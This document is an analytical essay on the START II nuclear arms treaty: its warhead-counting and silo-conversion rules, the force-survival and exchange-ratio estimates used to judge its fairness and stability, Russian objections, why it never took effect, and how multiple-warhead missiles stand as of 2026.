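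The United States had to remove only two warheads from each Minuteman III, but Russia had to remove five from each SS-19, one more than the rule allowed, so it needed the December exception. Article III did not name the SS-19 but allowed a country to subtract five warheads from each of up to 105 ICBMs of one existing type. These missiles could be deployed only in silos that had held the same type on July 31, 1991, when START I was signed.

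START II prohibited downloading (removing some of a missile's warheads) for the SS-18 and any new type of missile. Without the restriction on new types, a country might have developed a missile able to carry several warheads, deployed it with one, and kept the rest in storage.

START II also made downloading cheaper and easier to undo. Warheads sit on a platform at the front of the missile. In many cases, START I would have required a country to destroy that platform and install one with fewer places, but START II let it keep the original. The safeguard against reloading was legal, as Article III forbids putting warheads back on a downloaded missile or producing, testing or deploying any missile with more warheads than its attributed number.

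START I's similar prohibitions would not have been enough. A Trident missile that kept its old platform might count as four warheads under START II but still as eight under START I, so returning it to eight would not have violated START I. START II's ban on uploading, or putting removed warheads back on missiles, lasted only as long as the treaty did, and either country could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

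After January 1, 2003, neither country could produce, acquire, flight-test or deploy a MIRVed ICBM, though either could use leftover missiles to launch satellites. The negotiators added the word "acquire" because other countries, Ukraine in particular, had factories that could make advanced ballistic missiles. They also banned the transfer of heavy ICBMs to anyone, starting on the day of signature. START I would have allowed Russia to transfer SS-18s to Kazakhstan, which had 104 of them on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up. In an exchange of letters, Kozyrev promised to spare no effort to reach an agreement with Kazakhstan on moving those missiles to Russia. The American secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, replied that the United States was signing on the understanding that Russia would then destroy them.

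### Concrete and steel

The Americans wanted more than a promise about the 90 converted silos. Russia would remove the SS-18 and its launch canister (the tube that held it) from each silo, pour five meters of concrete into the bottom, and fix a steel ring near the top with an opening of no more than 2.9 meters. These changes would make the silo too short and too narrow for an SS-18. The replacement missile's canister could be no wider than 2.5 meters.

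The treaty's text would have allowed any single-warhead missile of that size, but Pavel Grachev, the Russian defense minister, promised in a letter to Cheney that Russia would install only missiles of the SS-25 type, a smaller missile that Russia already deployed on vehicles. The Bush administration called this promise politically binding, while in December 1995 the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations called the same exchange of letters legally binding. The disagreement affected only the choice of missile, because the concrete, the ring and the width limit were also in the treaty or its protocols.

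American inspectors could watch all of this. Russia had to give 30 days' notice before pouring concrete into a silo. Up to ten inspectors could then measure the depth from the silo door to the floor, watch the whole pour from a clear vantage point, and measure again once the concrete had hardened. The Russians suggested a cheaper method in which inspectors would come only for the two measurements. The Americans were interested, provided someone could find equipment to confirm that the concrete was sound throughout. The protocol allowed either method, and both let inspectors measure the ring.

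Once the new missiles were in place, the United States could make four inspections a year at the converted silos, in addition to those allowed under START I. Inspectors would check that the missile carried one warhead, that the ring was still there, and that the canister looked like the one Russia had shown them for the SS-25.

Russia had to eliminate the SS-18 missiles themselves, either by dismantling them or by using them to launch satellites. Workers dismantling a missile would drain the fuel, separate its parts, cut each stage and nozzle in two, and cut up and crush the section that held the warheads. Inspectors had to be present because satellite surveillance could not confirm that the objects being cut up were real missiles. The United States agreed to pay almost all the costs of inspecting the silo conversions.

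These precautions were far stricter than those for downloaded missiles. An SS-18 silo needed several meters of concrete and an immovable ring before it could count as holding one warhead. Downloading a Minuteman III, a Trident missile or one of the 105 SS-19s only required removing some of its warheads and letting inspectors check from time to time that nobody had put them back.

### How many weapons does a bomber carry?

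START II ended START I's undercounting of bomber weapons. Each bomber would count as the number of nuclear weapons for which it was "actually equipped", so an American B-52G carrying bombs and short-range missiles would count as twelve warheads instead of one.

The two delegations disagreed about what "actually equipped" meant. The Russians wanted to count the attachment points on each aircraft to work out the largest load it could carry. The Americans objected that their bombers had far more attachment points than they would use on a real mission. They agreed that each country would declare a figure for each type of bomber and could not equip any aircraft of that type with more. On December 29, 1992, Eagleburger gave Kozyrev a written assurance that the United States regarded this limit as an "absolute political and legal requirement". Kozyrev accepted the assurance two days later, which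 cleared the way for the treaty's articles on bombers.

The treaty required each side to exhibit one bomber of each type within 180 days of its taking effect, to show the weapon load it had declared. These exhibitions would have included the American B-2 stealth bomber for the first time, although the United States could cover its sensitive parts. To change a declared load, a country had to give 90 days' notice and hold another exhibition. Inspectors visiting air bases could also look at the bombers' weapons bays and the external points where they carried weapons.

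American negotiators explained that inspectors would usually find the bombers empty, because the United States no longer kept them on alert. Inspectors would therefore have to judge from the aircraft's fittings and from what their escort told them. The Bush administration acknowledged that the declared figure might often be lower than the number of weapons a bomber could physically hold. The count was much more realistic than START I's, but it relied more on the owner's word than measuring a silo did.

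Each country could also exclude up to 100 bombers from the total by assigning them to conventional missions, provided that they had never counted as carriers of long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The bombers needed no physical conversion, but they had to look different from nuclear bombers of the same type, in satellite images and during inspections. They had to operate from separate bases, at least 100 kilometers from any store of nuclear bombs, and their crews could not train for nuclear missions. A country could return a bomber to nuclear duty after 90 days' notice, but could not then exclude it again. The United States planned to use this rule for its B-1s and wanted the option of returning them to nuclear duty when its B-52Hs retired.

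### An equal ceiling and a rule about structure

START II applied the same limits to both countries, and its drafters used neutral wording throughout at Russia's request. Its data forms even had a place for the United States to report heavy ICBMs, though it had none.

An equal ceiling of 3,500 warheads would not by itself have removed the weapons that gave the most reason to strike first. Russia could have met it while keeping all 154 SS-18s that START I allowed. Those missiles would have carried 1,540 warheads, enough to aim three at each of the 500 silos the United States planned to keep. The zero in the table's last column prevented this by also restricting how a country could carry its warheads.

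If START II had banned MIRVed ICBMs without lowering the ceiling, a country could have used much of START I's allowance of 1,600 missiles and bombers per side for single-warhead ICBMs. It would then have had enough spare missiles to attack the other side's silos even at a poor exchange ratio. Miller had raised this danger about Midgetman.

Within these rules each government could arrange its forces as it liked, much as the Scowcroft Commission had recommended. The Congressional Research Service estimated what the two would choose, in figures that the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations published in 1995:

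| Estimated warheads under START II | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs, one warhead each | 500 | 805 |
| SLBMs | 1,680 | 1,712 |
| Bombers | 1,260 | 744 |
| Total | 3,440 | 3,261 |

The American submarine figure corresponds to 14 Trident submarines with five warheads on each missile. The Bush administration had expected 18 submarines with four warheads on each missile. The change would have been much greater for Russia, whose share of warheads on land-based missiles would have dropped from 58 percent at the end of 1994 to 25 percent, while the share on submarines would have risen from 25 percent to 52 percent.

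## Would START II have been fair and stabilizing?

In December 1995 the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations recommended START II to the full Senate, arguing that it preserved both parity and stability. The treaty also needed the approval of the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, where many deputies thought it preserved neither. The committee's report estimated each side's forces in enough detail to check much of what both camps claimed.

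### The American case

General Shalikashvili testified that MIRVed ICBMs had given both countries a much greater incentive to shoot first in a crisis, and that abolishing them would reduce that incentive. An American silo with one warhead would be a less valuable target. Because the two countries would have roughly equal numbers of warheads, Russia would have to use so many against those silos that it would have fewer left than the United States.

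The force estimates suggest that Russia would have gained less from attacking American silos under START II than under START I. Under START I, Russia could have aimed two warheads at each of 550 American silos by using 1,100 of its 6,784 warheads, or 16 percent. If each warhead had a 0.8 chance of destroying its silo, the attack would have destroyed about 1,390 American warheads, or 1.26 for each one used. Under START II, the same attack on 500 silos would have taken 1,000 of Russia's 3,261 warheads, or 31 percent, and destroyed about 480, or 0.48 for each one used. Russia would also have had to use submarine missiles, because its ICBMs would have carried only 805 warheads.

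Ambassador Linton Brooks, an American START negotiator, told the committee that even if poverty shrank Russia's arsenal without a treaty, economics would not push Russia toward a stabilizing force. The cheapest way for Russia to cut was to keep its newer SS-18s and SS-24s, which carried ten warheads each, and scrap its submarines and expensive single-warhead mobile missiles.

Some Russian opponents of the treaty wanted to do much the same. The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* describes proposals to extend the life of the SS-18s, build a new factory for large missiles, and put three warheads on the SS-27, a new missile designed for one. Brooks was therefore right about where the pressure led. But the SS-18 factory was in Ukraine, so Russia could keep these missiles cheaply only until they wore out.

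### How many American warheads would survive?

The committee estimated how much of the American force would survive a first strike. It used its survival rates of 10 percent for silos and 65 percent for Tridents, and assumed that 30 percent of bomber weapons under day-to-day alert would survive. The last two rows of the table show the results with no bombers on alert.

| American warheads | December 1994 | START I | START II |
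|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 2,499 | 1,444 | 500 |
| SLBMs | 3,648 | 3,456 | 1,680 |
| Bombers | 4,884 | 4,504 | 1,260 |
| Total | 11,031 | 9,404 | 3,440 |
| Survivors at the committee's rates | about 4,090 | about 3,740 | 1,520 |
| Share surviving | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Survivors with no bombers on alert | about 2,620 | about 2,390 | about 1,140 |
| Share surviving | 24% | 25% | 33% |

The committee concluded from the rise to 44 percent that the two treaties would make the American force more survivable. But the number of surviving warheads would fall by more than 60 percent, and deterrence depends on that number. The drop matters less than it might seem, because 1,520 warheads could still do catastrophic damage and the Russian force would also shrink by about two thirds.

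The rise in the surviving share is also almost no evidence about the effect of banning MIRVed ICBMs, because the committee used the same 10 percent survival rate for silos whether a missile carried one warhead or ten. If the United States had kept its 500 land-based warheads on 50 MX missiles instead of 500 Minutemen, the method would still have given 1,520 surviving warheads. The surviving share rises because the mix of forces shifted. Between START I and START II, the ICBM share of American warheads barely changes, from 15.4 to 14.5 percent, while the submarine share rises from 37 to 49 percent and the bomber share falls from 48 to 37 percent.

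For START II, a 10 percent survival rate for silos is probably too low. The committee described the SS-18 as the only Russian missile believed capable of destroying hardened targets, and the treaty would have eliminated it. If Russia's other missiles could destroy only half the American silos, 250 land-based warheads would survive instead of 50, raising the total number of surviving warheads to 1,720, or half the force.

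The rate for bombers errs in the other direction. The United States had taken its bombers off alert in September 1991, and the committee warned that an attack with little or no notice could destroy nearly all of them. Without them, the surviving share under START II drops to 33 percent. The share for 1994 also drops, from 37 to 24 percent, because the bombers were off alert then too. The improvement under the treaty is therefore bigger than the committee reported, though from a lower starting point.

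About 96 percent of the surviving warheads would then be on submarines. Only eight to ten of the 14 Tridents, with 120 warheads each, would be at sea at any time. The United States had 40 missile submarines during the Cold War, and the committee worried that an enemy would now have fewer to find. It quoted an American naval intelligence report that Russia's front-line submarines were in some respects as quiet as America's best, or quieter. The Congressional Budget Office was less concerned. Its *Rethinking the Trident Force* (1993) considered fleets as small as ten submarines, and noted that Russia was keeping many of its attack submarines in port and might find it hard to resume aggressively hunting American submarines quickly.

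### Which warheads could destroy silos?

The force estimates also give the number of attacking warheads available for each enemy ICBM, which is a rough measure of warheads per aimpoint:

| Warheads per enemy ICBM | START I | START II |
|---|---|---|
| Russian ICBM warheads | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Russian ICBM and SLBM warheads | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| American ICBM warheads | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| American ICBM and SLBM warheads | 8.9 | 2.7 |

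All four ratios fall. The ratio for American silos depends heavily on whether Russian submarine warheads are counted. Russia would have 1.6 warheads per silo without them, too few to aim two at each, and 5.0 with them, more than twice as many as it would need.

The lower figure is more realistic. If the SS-18 was the only Russian missile that could reliably destroy silos, the submarine missiles and remaining land missiles can be left out, and the relevant ratio falls from 2.8 SS-18 warheads per American silo under START I to zero under START II. A cautious American planner would not have relied on zero, since American intelligence had once judged the SS-19 to be about as accurate as the SS-18. But Russian weapons designers agreed that their submarine missiles were less accurate than American ones.

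Those American missiles were improving. In 1986 the Congressional Budget Office described the Trident II (D5) as nearly twice as accurate as the missile it would replace. The office also reported concern that the new missile would make it harder to keep a crisis from escalating to nuclear war.

By 1993 the Congressional Budget Office was distinguishing targets by the blast pressure they could withstand. Older Russian silos could withstand up to 1,000 pounds per square inch, and newer ones more than 3,000. Replacing the older C4 missiles with D5s would increase the Navy's ability to destroy the older silos. Destroying the newest silos required the W-88, the more powerful of the D5's two warheads. The Navy had a limited number of W-88s, so not all of the 1,680 submarine warheads in the START II force could threaten every Russian silo.

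Even so, the United States would have had plenty of submarine warheads. Besides the 105 SS-19s and the 90 missiles in converted SS-18 silos, the committee estimated that Russia would have 610 missiles of the SS-25 type. If Russia put all 610 on vehicles, it would have had only 195 missile silos, and the United States would have had more than eight submarine warheads for each.

START II would have left the United States able to attack Russian silos but greatly reduced what it could gain by doing so. Under START I, aiming two warheads at each of 154 SS-18 silos would have taken 308 warheads and destroyed an average of about 1,480 Russian warheads, or 4.8 for each one used. Under START II, attacking the 195 remaining silos in the same way would have taken 390 warheads and destroyed about 187, or 0.48 for each one used.

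### The Russian objection to exempting submarines

Voronin, Voronov and colleagues (1995), weapons scientists at Arzamas-16, one of Russia's nuclear design centers, argued against START II in a Moscow newspaper article, *Nuclear `Pincher'*. They wrote that geography had given the two countries different forces. The United States had open oceans and overseas bases, while Russia was a continental power that had reached parity through its land missiles. Russian submarines had to leave through narrow waters that American listening posts and patrol aircraft monitored.

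START II banned the multiple-warhead missiles Russia relied on most and spared those the United States relied on most. The scientists thought a fair treaty would lower the ceiling on warheads and let each country keep its own mix of forces. They wrote that earlier treaties had done this and that START II was the first to interfere with that mix. That is an exaggeration, because SALT II had a separate limit on MIRVed ICBMs and START I halved the number of SS-18s. START II did go further than either by banning MIRVed ICBMs entirely.

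The scientists then argued that the Trident fit the American definition of a destabilizing weapon because it carried several accurate warheads, could reach its target quickly, and moved on submarines that Russia could not track. They asked why a submarine missile that could destroy other missiles was acceptable if a silo missile was dangerous for the same reason. *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, also called the Trident II destabilizing because it could destroy missile silos.

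American officials answered that submarines were meant only for retaliation, because they were so likely to survive, while MIRVed ICBMs could be used in a first strike. That answer addresses only half of Schelling's test, which requires that a weapon be neither vulnerable to a first strike nor capable of one. Submarines at sea are hard to destroy, so an American president would feel no pressure to fire their missiles early. But the Trident II missiles they carry are capable of a first strike, which puts that pressure on Russian leaders, who might fear for their own silos.

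The ban also covered mobile missiles, which did not fit the American argument about vulnerable silos. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT had complained that the American position on START I ignored the difference between silo-based and mobile missiles. This complaint applies more strongly to START II. Under START I, Russia was expected to keep 96 SS-24s on trains, with 960 warheads. By the Senate committee's survival rates, at least 80 percent of those would survive if Russia scattered the trains in time, a higher rate than for Tridents.

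Perhaps the strongest Russian argument was that START II would have put a larger share of Russia's warheads on submarines in port, where the submarines sat together and would be much easier to destroy than at sea. Voronin and colleagues wrote that fewer than a third of Russia's missile submarines were on duty, compared with 80 percent of America's. (The Congressional Budget Office put the American figure at two thirds.) If two thirds of Russia's submarine warheads were in port, they would make up 35 percent of the Russian force under START II, compared with 21 percent under START I.

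Russia would keep about 650 warheads after a surprise attack if a third of its submarine warheads were at sea, its bombers were off alert, and 10 percent of its land-based warheads in silos and garrisons survived. By the same method, the United States would keep about 1,140. Russia could raise its total to about 1,080 by dispersing 610 mobile missiles before the attack, if 80 percent of them survived. Russia would therefore be more exposed than the United States in a crisis, and its best remedy would be to disperse its missiles, which American officers might read as preparation for war.

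START II did not create this weakness. On the same assumptions, 14 percent of Russia's warheads would have survived under START I and 20 percent under START II, although more warheads in total would have survived under START I. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations expected the treaty to have very little effect on Russia's submarines and bombers, because Russia would have retired most of the ones it was losing anyway. The treaty did not require Russia to put half its warheads at sea, but it did take away the land missiles Russia had relied on while its submarines stayed in port.

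The scientists suggested one alternative that would eliminate MIRVed missiles on both land and sea, as Yeltsin had proposed in January 1992, along with sea-launched cruise missiles. With one warhead on each of 336 Trident missiles, the United States would have had about one missile warhead for each Russian ICBM, instead of 2.7. Russian submarines in port would also have been less valuable targets. But with no bombers on alert, the number of American warheads surviving a surprise attack would have fallen from about 1,140 to 270. START II's exemption for submarine missiles left the United States with more weapons for a first strike than a total ban would have, but also far more for retaliation.

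### The ability to put warheads back

Russian critics also objected that the United States could rebuild its force faster than Russia if the treaty collapsed. Miasnikov (1996), in *Problems of START-2 Treaty ratification in Russia*, estimated that the United States could return nearly 3,500 warheads to service fairly cheaply and quickly. Adding two warheads to each of 500 Minuteman missiles would restore 1,000, and adding three to each of 336 Trident missiles would restore 1,008. Most of the rest would go on bombers that the United States planned to assign to conventional missions.

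Russia could add at most 800 warheads, because START II required it to scrap nearly all its MIRVed ICBMs. Returning five warheads to each of the 105 SS-19s would add 525. Miasnikov also assumed that Russia would remove two warheads from each of 120 submarine missiles to meet the treaty's limits, and could later return those 240.

The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT estimated that the United States could add more than 4,000 weapons and Russia about 500. Its estimate for American missiles was close to Miasnikov's, but it counted over 2,200 weapons on B-1B bombers alone. On either estimate, the United States could roughly double its force, while Russia could expand its own by no more than a quarter.

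START II banned uploading, but the ban would lapse if either country withdrew. The Russians were right that American officials wanted to keep the ability to upload. According to the Moscow center's summary, the Defense Department's 1994 review of nuclear policy called for keeping the means to double the arsenal rapidly if a hostile government took power in Russia. The Congressional Budget Office also counted extra room on Trident missiles as an advantage if Russia broke out of the treaty.

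The American ability to upload warheads mainly threatened arms-race stability. Voronin and colleagues wrote that the number of warheads on American ICBMs could more than double overnight, but crews would have had to open 500 silos and bring missile submarines into port, which is too slow for a surprise attack. Over months, however, uploading could have undone much of what START II achieved. Full loads on the Minuteman and Trident missiles would have raised the number of American warheads per Russian ICBM from 2.7 to 5.2. They would also have made Minuteman silos more tempting targets, because a two-warhead attack on a silo would have destroyed an average of 1.44 warheads for each one used, instead of 0.48.

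Some Russian supporters of START II wanted to fix the problem in the next treaty. Alexei Arbatov, a liberal deputy on the Duma's defense committee, and Colonel Petr Romashkin suggested that START III could require both sides to destroy the warheads they removed. When Bill Clinton and Yeltsin met at Helsinki in March 1997, they chose a ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads apiece for START III and agreed that its negotiators would also address warhead stockpiles. The Carnegie Endowment (1997) reported that the Helsinki agreements had dealt with Russia's principal concerns about START II.

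That assessment was too generous. According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents replied that Helsinki did not guarantee a START III treaty, and that the United States might have little interest in one because START II suited it so well. The opponents had the better argument, because START II would have required Russia to destroy its missiles, while the American obligation to destroy stored warheads depended on a treaty that nobody had negotiated.

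### The cost of new missiles

After giving up its MIRVed missiles, Russia would have had to build single-warhead ones to stay near 3,500 warheads. Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the Duma's defense committee, estimated that Russia would need 500 to 700 new missiles, costing $40–50 billion including silos and infrastructure (roughly $60–100 million per missile). Miasnikov's paper puts the number of new missiles at nearly 1,000. The United States could have met the limits mostly by removing warheads from missiles it already had.

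William Perry, the American defense secretary, went to the Duma in October 1996 to argue that START II would save both countries money. RFE/RL's *Russia* (1996) quotes him calling the treaty "fair" and saying it "gives neither side an advantage". The United States had by then provided about $750 million to help Russia dismantle nuclear weapons, but this did not help with the much larger cost of building new missiles. Few people in Moscow accepted that the treaty was even-handed. Many Russians who favored ratification conceded that it benefited the United States, and the Jamestown Foundation's *The Changes Moscow Wants in START II* described this as the general view.

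The supporters' better argument was that Russia would do worse without the treaty. Robert Bell of the US National Security Council reportedly claimed that Russia could not afford more than 2,500 warheads in any case, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Duma seemingly unswayed by Perry START II appeal* (1996). Vladimir Lukin, chairman of the Duma's international affairs committee, warned that if Russia rejected START II, the United States would keep more than 8,000 warheads and Russia would become a second-rate nuclear power. Some Russian forecasters expected their country's force to fall to about 1,500 warheads as old weapons wore out. The United States would then outnumber Russia by a little over two to one with the 3,500 warheads START II allowed, and by more than five to one with 8,000.

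Opponents replied that the forecast of 1,500 assumed Russia would give up its MIRVed missiles, and that keeping them was the affordable way to match the United States. This was probably true in the short run, as Brooks had told the Senate. But Russia would then have kept the silos that were the most rewarding targets for an American first strike. The 1997 agreement to extend the deadline to the end of 2007 also weakened the opponents' argument, because the Yeltsin government said that most of these missiles would have reached the end of their service lives by then.

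Arbatov (2000) said that many deputies voted for the treaty mainly to avoid spending more on nuclear forces. Liberals like Arbatov preferred to spend the money on a volunteer army, better living standards and the most advanced parts of the defense industry.

The Moscow center also favored ratification, although it thought the treaty had tilted the balance sharply against Russia. It considered even START II's limits higher than necessary, and argued that Russia needed enough surviving weapons to do unacceptable damage in retaliation, which it could have without matching the United States. On that view, Russia could have built fewer than Rokhlin's 500 to 700 missiles and spent some of the savings on keeping mobile missiles dispersed and submarines at sea. Much of the $40–50 billion would have paid for numerical parity, which the treaty did not require.

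## Why did START II never take effect, and where do multiple-warhead missiles stand now?

START II could take effect only when the United States and Russia exchanged their documents of ratification, and they never did. The US Senate gave its consent on January 26, 1996. The Duma did not approve the treaty until April 14, 2000, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the terms it approved differed from those the Senate had approved.

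The Senate had voted on the 1993 text. The protocol of September 26, 1997, which moved the final deadline to the end of 2007, also needed the approval of both the Senate and the Duma. The Duma approved the protocol, but the Senate never voted on it.

The Duma also set conditions, and those described in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty II* (2022) concern missile defense, though Duma members had also objected for years to NATO's eastward expansion and to American actions in Kosovo and Iraq. The United States had to keep to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which barred each country from defending its whole territory against long-range missiles. The Senate also had to approve an addendum distinguishing those banned defenses from permitted defenses against shorter-range missiles. Many Republican senators wanted a national missile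 defense and saw no reason to strengthen a treaty that forbade one, and the Senate never approved the addendum.

In December 2001 George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002, and on June 14 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

Even with both parliaments' support, the ban might not have lasted. START II was to stay in force only as long as START I, which expired in December 2009. Under the 1997 timetable, the two countries would have been free of MIRVed land missiles for less than two years before they had to extend START I or write the ban into a new treaty to keep it in force.

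### Why missile defense worried Russia more

Kent's calculations for RAND had shown that a missile defense weakens a small retaliation more than a large one, and START II would have made Russia's retaliation smaller. If a surprise attack caught Russia's bombers on the ground and most of its submarines in port, about 950 of its warheads would have survived under START I and about 650 under START II. A defense able to stop 200 warheads would have blocked 21 percent of the retaliation under START I and 31 percent under START II. The United States would have kept about 1,140 warheads under START II, and Russia's only defense against long-range missiles protected Moscow.

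A country can overwhelm a defense by firing more warheads at it, and adding warheads to existing missiles is cheaper than building new missiles. START II forbade this on land-based missiles. Suppose the United States built a defense able to stop 100 warheads, and Russia wanted 100 more surviving warheads to compensate. With one warhead per missile, and 80 percent of dispersed mobile missiles surviving, Russia would have needed 125 new missiles. They would have cost $7.5–12.5 billion at the $60–100 million apiece that Rokhlin's estimate implied. If the new missiles were in silos, where the Senate committee expected only 10 percent to survive, Russia would have needed 1,000. Without the ban, it could have put two extra warheads on each of 63 mobile missiles it already had.

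The defense the United States actually built was small. At the end of 2017 it had 44 long-range interceptors, which would have stopped 7 percent of those 650 warheads if every one had hit. The Duma's conditions made sense as insurance, even though they look excessive beside that system. Russia would have been scrapping missiles it could hardly afford to replace, and without the ABM Treaty no agreement limited how many interceptors the United States might add later.

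### What the United States did anyway

The Air Force retired its 50 MX missiles between 2002 and 2005. In 2010 the Obama administration decided to put a single warhead on every Minuteman III, arguing that this would reduce the incentive to strike first, and the Air Force finished the work in 2014. An official count from September 2022, in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, shows 396 deployed Minuteman missiles with 396 warheads. The 220 deployed Tridents carried 981 warheads, an average of between four and five each.

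Washington could do this alone because the exchange ratio depends on how many warheads the targeted missile carries, regardless of how many Russia puts on its own missiles. With two warheads aimed at each silo, the ratio was 4.8 for the MX and is 0.48 for a single-warhead Minuteman.

Russia still deploys MIRVed land missiles. The most detailed public estimates of current forces come from the Nuclear Notebook, a series by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists. Its paper *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia had about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads in March 2026, far below START II's ceiling of 3,500. About 704 were on submarine missiles, for which the limit was 1,750, but roughly 810 were on MIRVed land missiles, where START II allowed none. The forces the United States currently deploys would meet all of the treaty's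 final limits.

### Treaties that left the structure alone

Bush and Vladimir Putin had signed a replacement, the Moscow Treaty, on May 24, 2002, three weeks before Russia renounced START II. It limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, when it was due to expire. The treaty had no inspections of its own and let each government decide the makeup of its force, so Russia could keep as many ten-warhead missiles as fitted under the total.

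New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, restored inspections but preserved that freedom. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* lists the treaty's limits as 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 missiles and bombers in total, deployed or not. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

The limit on launchers gave both sides a mild reason to keep MIRVs, much as SALT had. A country with one warhead on each of 700 launchers would have used less than half its warhead allowance, and using all of it took an average of 2.2 per launcher. In September 2022 the United States had 1,420 warheads on 659 launchers, or 2.2 per launcher, and Russia had 1,549 on 540, or 2.9 per launcher. The warhead totals were roughly equal, which satisfied the aim of parity, but Russia had reached its total with fewer launchers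 and more warheads on each, the kind of force that START II would have forbidden on land.

### After February 2026

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. When it expired in February 2026, the Trump administration turned the offer down, and an assistant secretary, Christopher Yeaw, called New START a "bad deal". Russia said it would observe the limits anyway as long as the United States did. Putin is to reconsider in 2027.

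The inspections had stopped long before, in March 2020, when the two countries paused them because of COVID-19. They never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. By then the two countries had carried out 328 on-site inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Each side now has to rely on weaker evidence to estimate how many warheads the other's missiles carry.

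*Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox 2026), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned that the two countries could field hundreds of additional warheads within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. The Notebook estimates an increase of up to 60 percent for Russia. Bombers would take hours or days to arm, and submarines would take months. Russia's ICBMs, the weapons that most affect the reward for striking first, would take the longest, and changing the load on all of them could take several years.

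### Land missiles in the United States and Russia

In early 2026 the United States had 400 Minuteman III missiles, each with one warhead, and another 50 empty silos ready for use. It has enough warheads to raise the number on its ICBMs to 800, and the Air Force occasionally test-fires a Minuteman with several unarmed reentry vehicles to show that it still can. In 2023 a congressional commission recommended putting multiple warheads back on U.S. land missiles. After New START expired, Air Force Global Strike Command said it was ready to do so if ordered, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

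With 800 warheads in 400 silos, Russia could again destroy more warheads than it used in an attack, which would reverse the main benefit of de-MIRVing. Uploading would also add little to the American ability to retaliate, since the extra warheads would be in the most vulnerable part of the force.

Delays to the Sentinel, the Minuteman's replacement, may increase the pressure to load more warheads on existing missiles. In 2024 the Pentagon put the program's cost at $141 billion and expected it to run several years late. The Air Force had estimated in an earlier briefing that a three-year delay could leave about 85 fewer missiles on alert, and Kristensen and colleagues suggest that the Pentagon might compensate by putting more warheads on the rest. Losey (2026) reported in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* that, as of February 2026, the Air Force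 expected the Sentinel in the early 2030s. The existing silos have proved unsuitable for refurbishment, and the Air Force may have to buy land for 120 new ones, according to Hadley (2026) in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*. The Sentinel will be able to carry more than one warhead, possibly two.

Russia has put multiple warheads on the SS-27, as START II's opponents in the Duma wanted. The modified missile, the Yars, carries up to three warheads. Russia has about 200 Yars missiles, mostly on vehicles, and is using them to replace the single-warhead version. The Notebook says this replacement could add several hundred warheads, but that seems too high. Russia deployed 78 of the single-warhead missiles, and replacing them all with three-warhead missiles would add only 156 warheads.

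About 40 SS-18s also remain in service. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has reduced them to five warheads each, though they can carry ten. Their successor, the Sarmat, is years late. A test in September 2024 badly damaged its silo, and the flight on May 12, 2026 was the first known success since April 2022. Russia may eventually put Sarmats in up to 46 silos. If each carried ten warheads, an American attacker could use 92 warheads to destroy about 440, the same ratio as for the SS-18 under START I.

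Other countries are adopting the technology. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report that India has fielded a MIRV-capable missile of intermediate range, and that Pakistan and North Korea are working on their own, in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. Britain and France have long had MIRVs on their submarines.

### Warheads per aimpoint in 2026

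The Notebook's estimates allow the same calculation that the Senate committee's figures allowed for START II. Russia has about 890 deployed warheads on ICBMs and 700 on submarine missiles, against 400 American ICBMs. The United States has 400 deployed warheads on ICBMs and about 970 on submarine missiles, against 324 Russian ICBMs. The last column shows the result if both countries loaded their ICBMs fully and left their submarine missiles as they are.

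| Warheads per enemy ICBM | START II (estimate) | Early 2026 | With ICBMs fully loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian ICBM warheads | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Russian ICBM and SLBM warheads | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| American ICBM warheads | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| American ICBM and SLBM warheads | 2.7 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

The American ratios are higher than they would have been under START II, even though the United States has fewer warheads than the treaty allowed, because Russia has so few missiles. The Congressional Research Service had expected Russia to have 805 single-warhead ICBMs under START II, but Russia has 324 ICBMs, most with several warheads each.

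A US attack on Russian silos would destroy about three times as many warheads for each one used as a Russian attack on American silos. If Russia could not tell which 50 American silos were empty, it would have to target all 450. At two warheads per silo, it would need 900, slightly more than it has deployed on all its ICBMs, and would destroy about 384 American warheads, or 0.43 for each one used. Russia has ICBMs in only about 126 silos, which hold some 334 warheads. The United States could attack these with 252 warheads and destroy about 320, or 1.3 for each one used.

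So the United States, which gave up MIRVs on land, now has silos that are poor targets, and Russian leaders have more to fear from waiting. Russia's 198 vehicle-mounted missiles make this less serious, provided that they have left their garrisons. The United States applies the same principle to its bombers, whose crews practice moving them among many small airfields to give an enemy more targets to hit.

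### The effect of a third arsenal

Since 2020 China has been building about 350 missile silos, more than Russia has and about three quarters as many as the United States has. The Notebook team's *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* counts 320 for solid-fuel missiles in three northern desert fields and 30 for older liquid-fuel missiles in the mountains. The desert silos are about three kilometers apart, too far for one warhead to destroy two.

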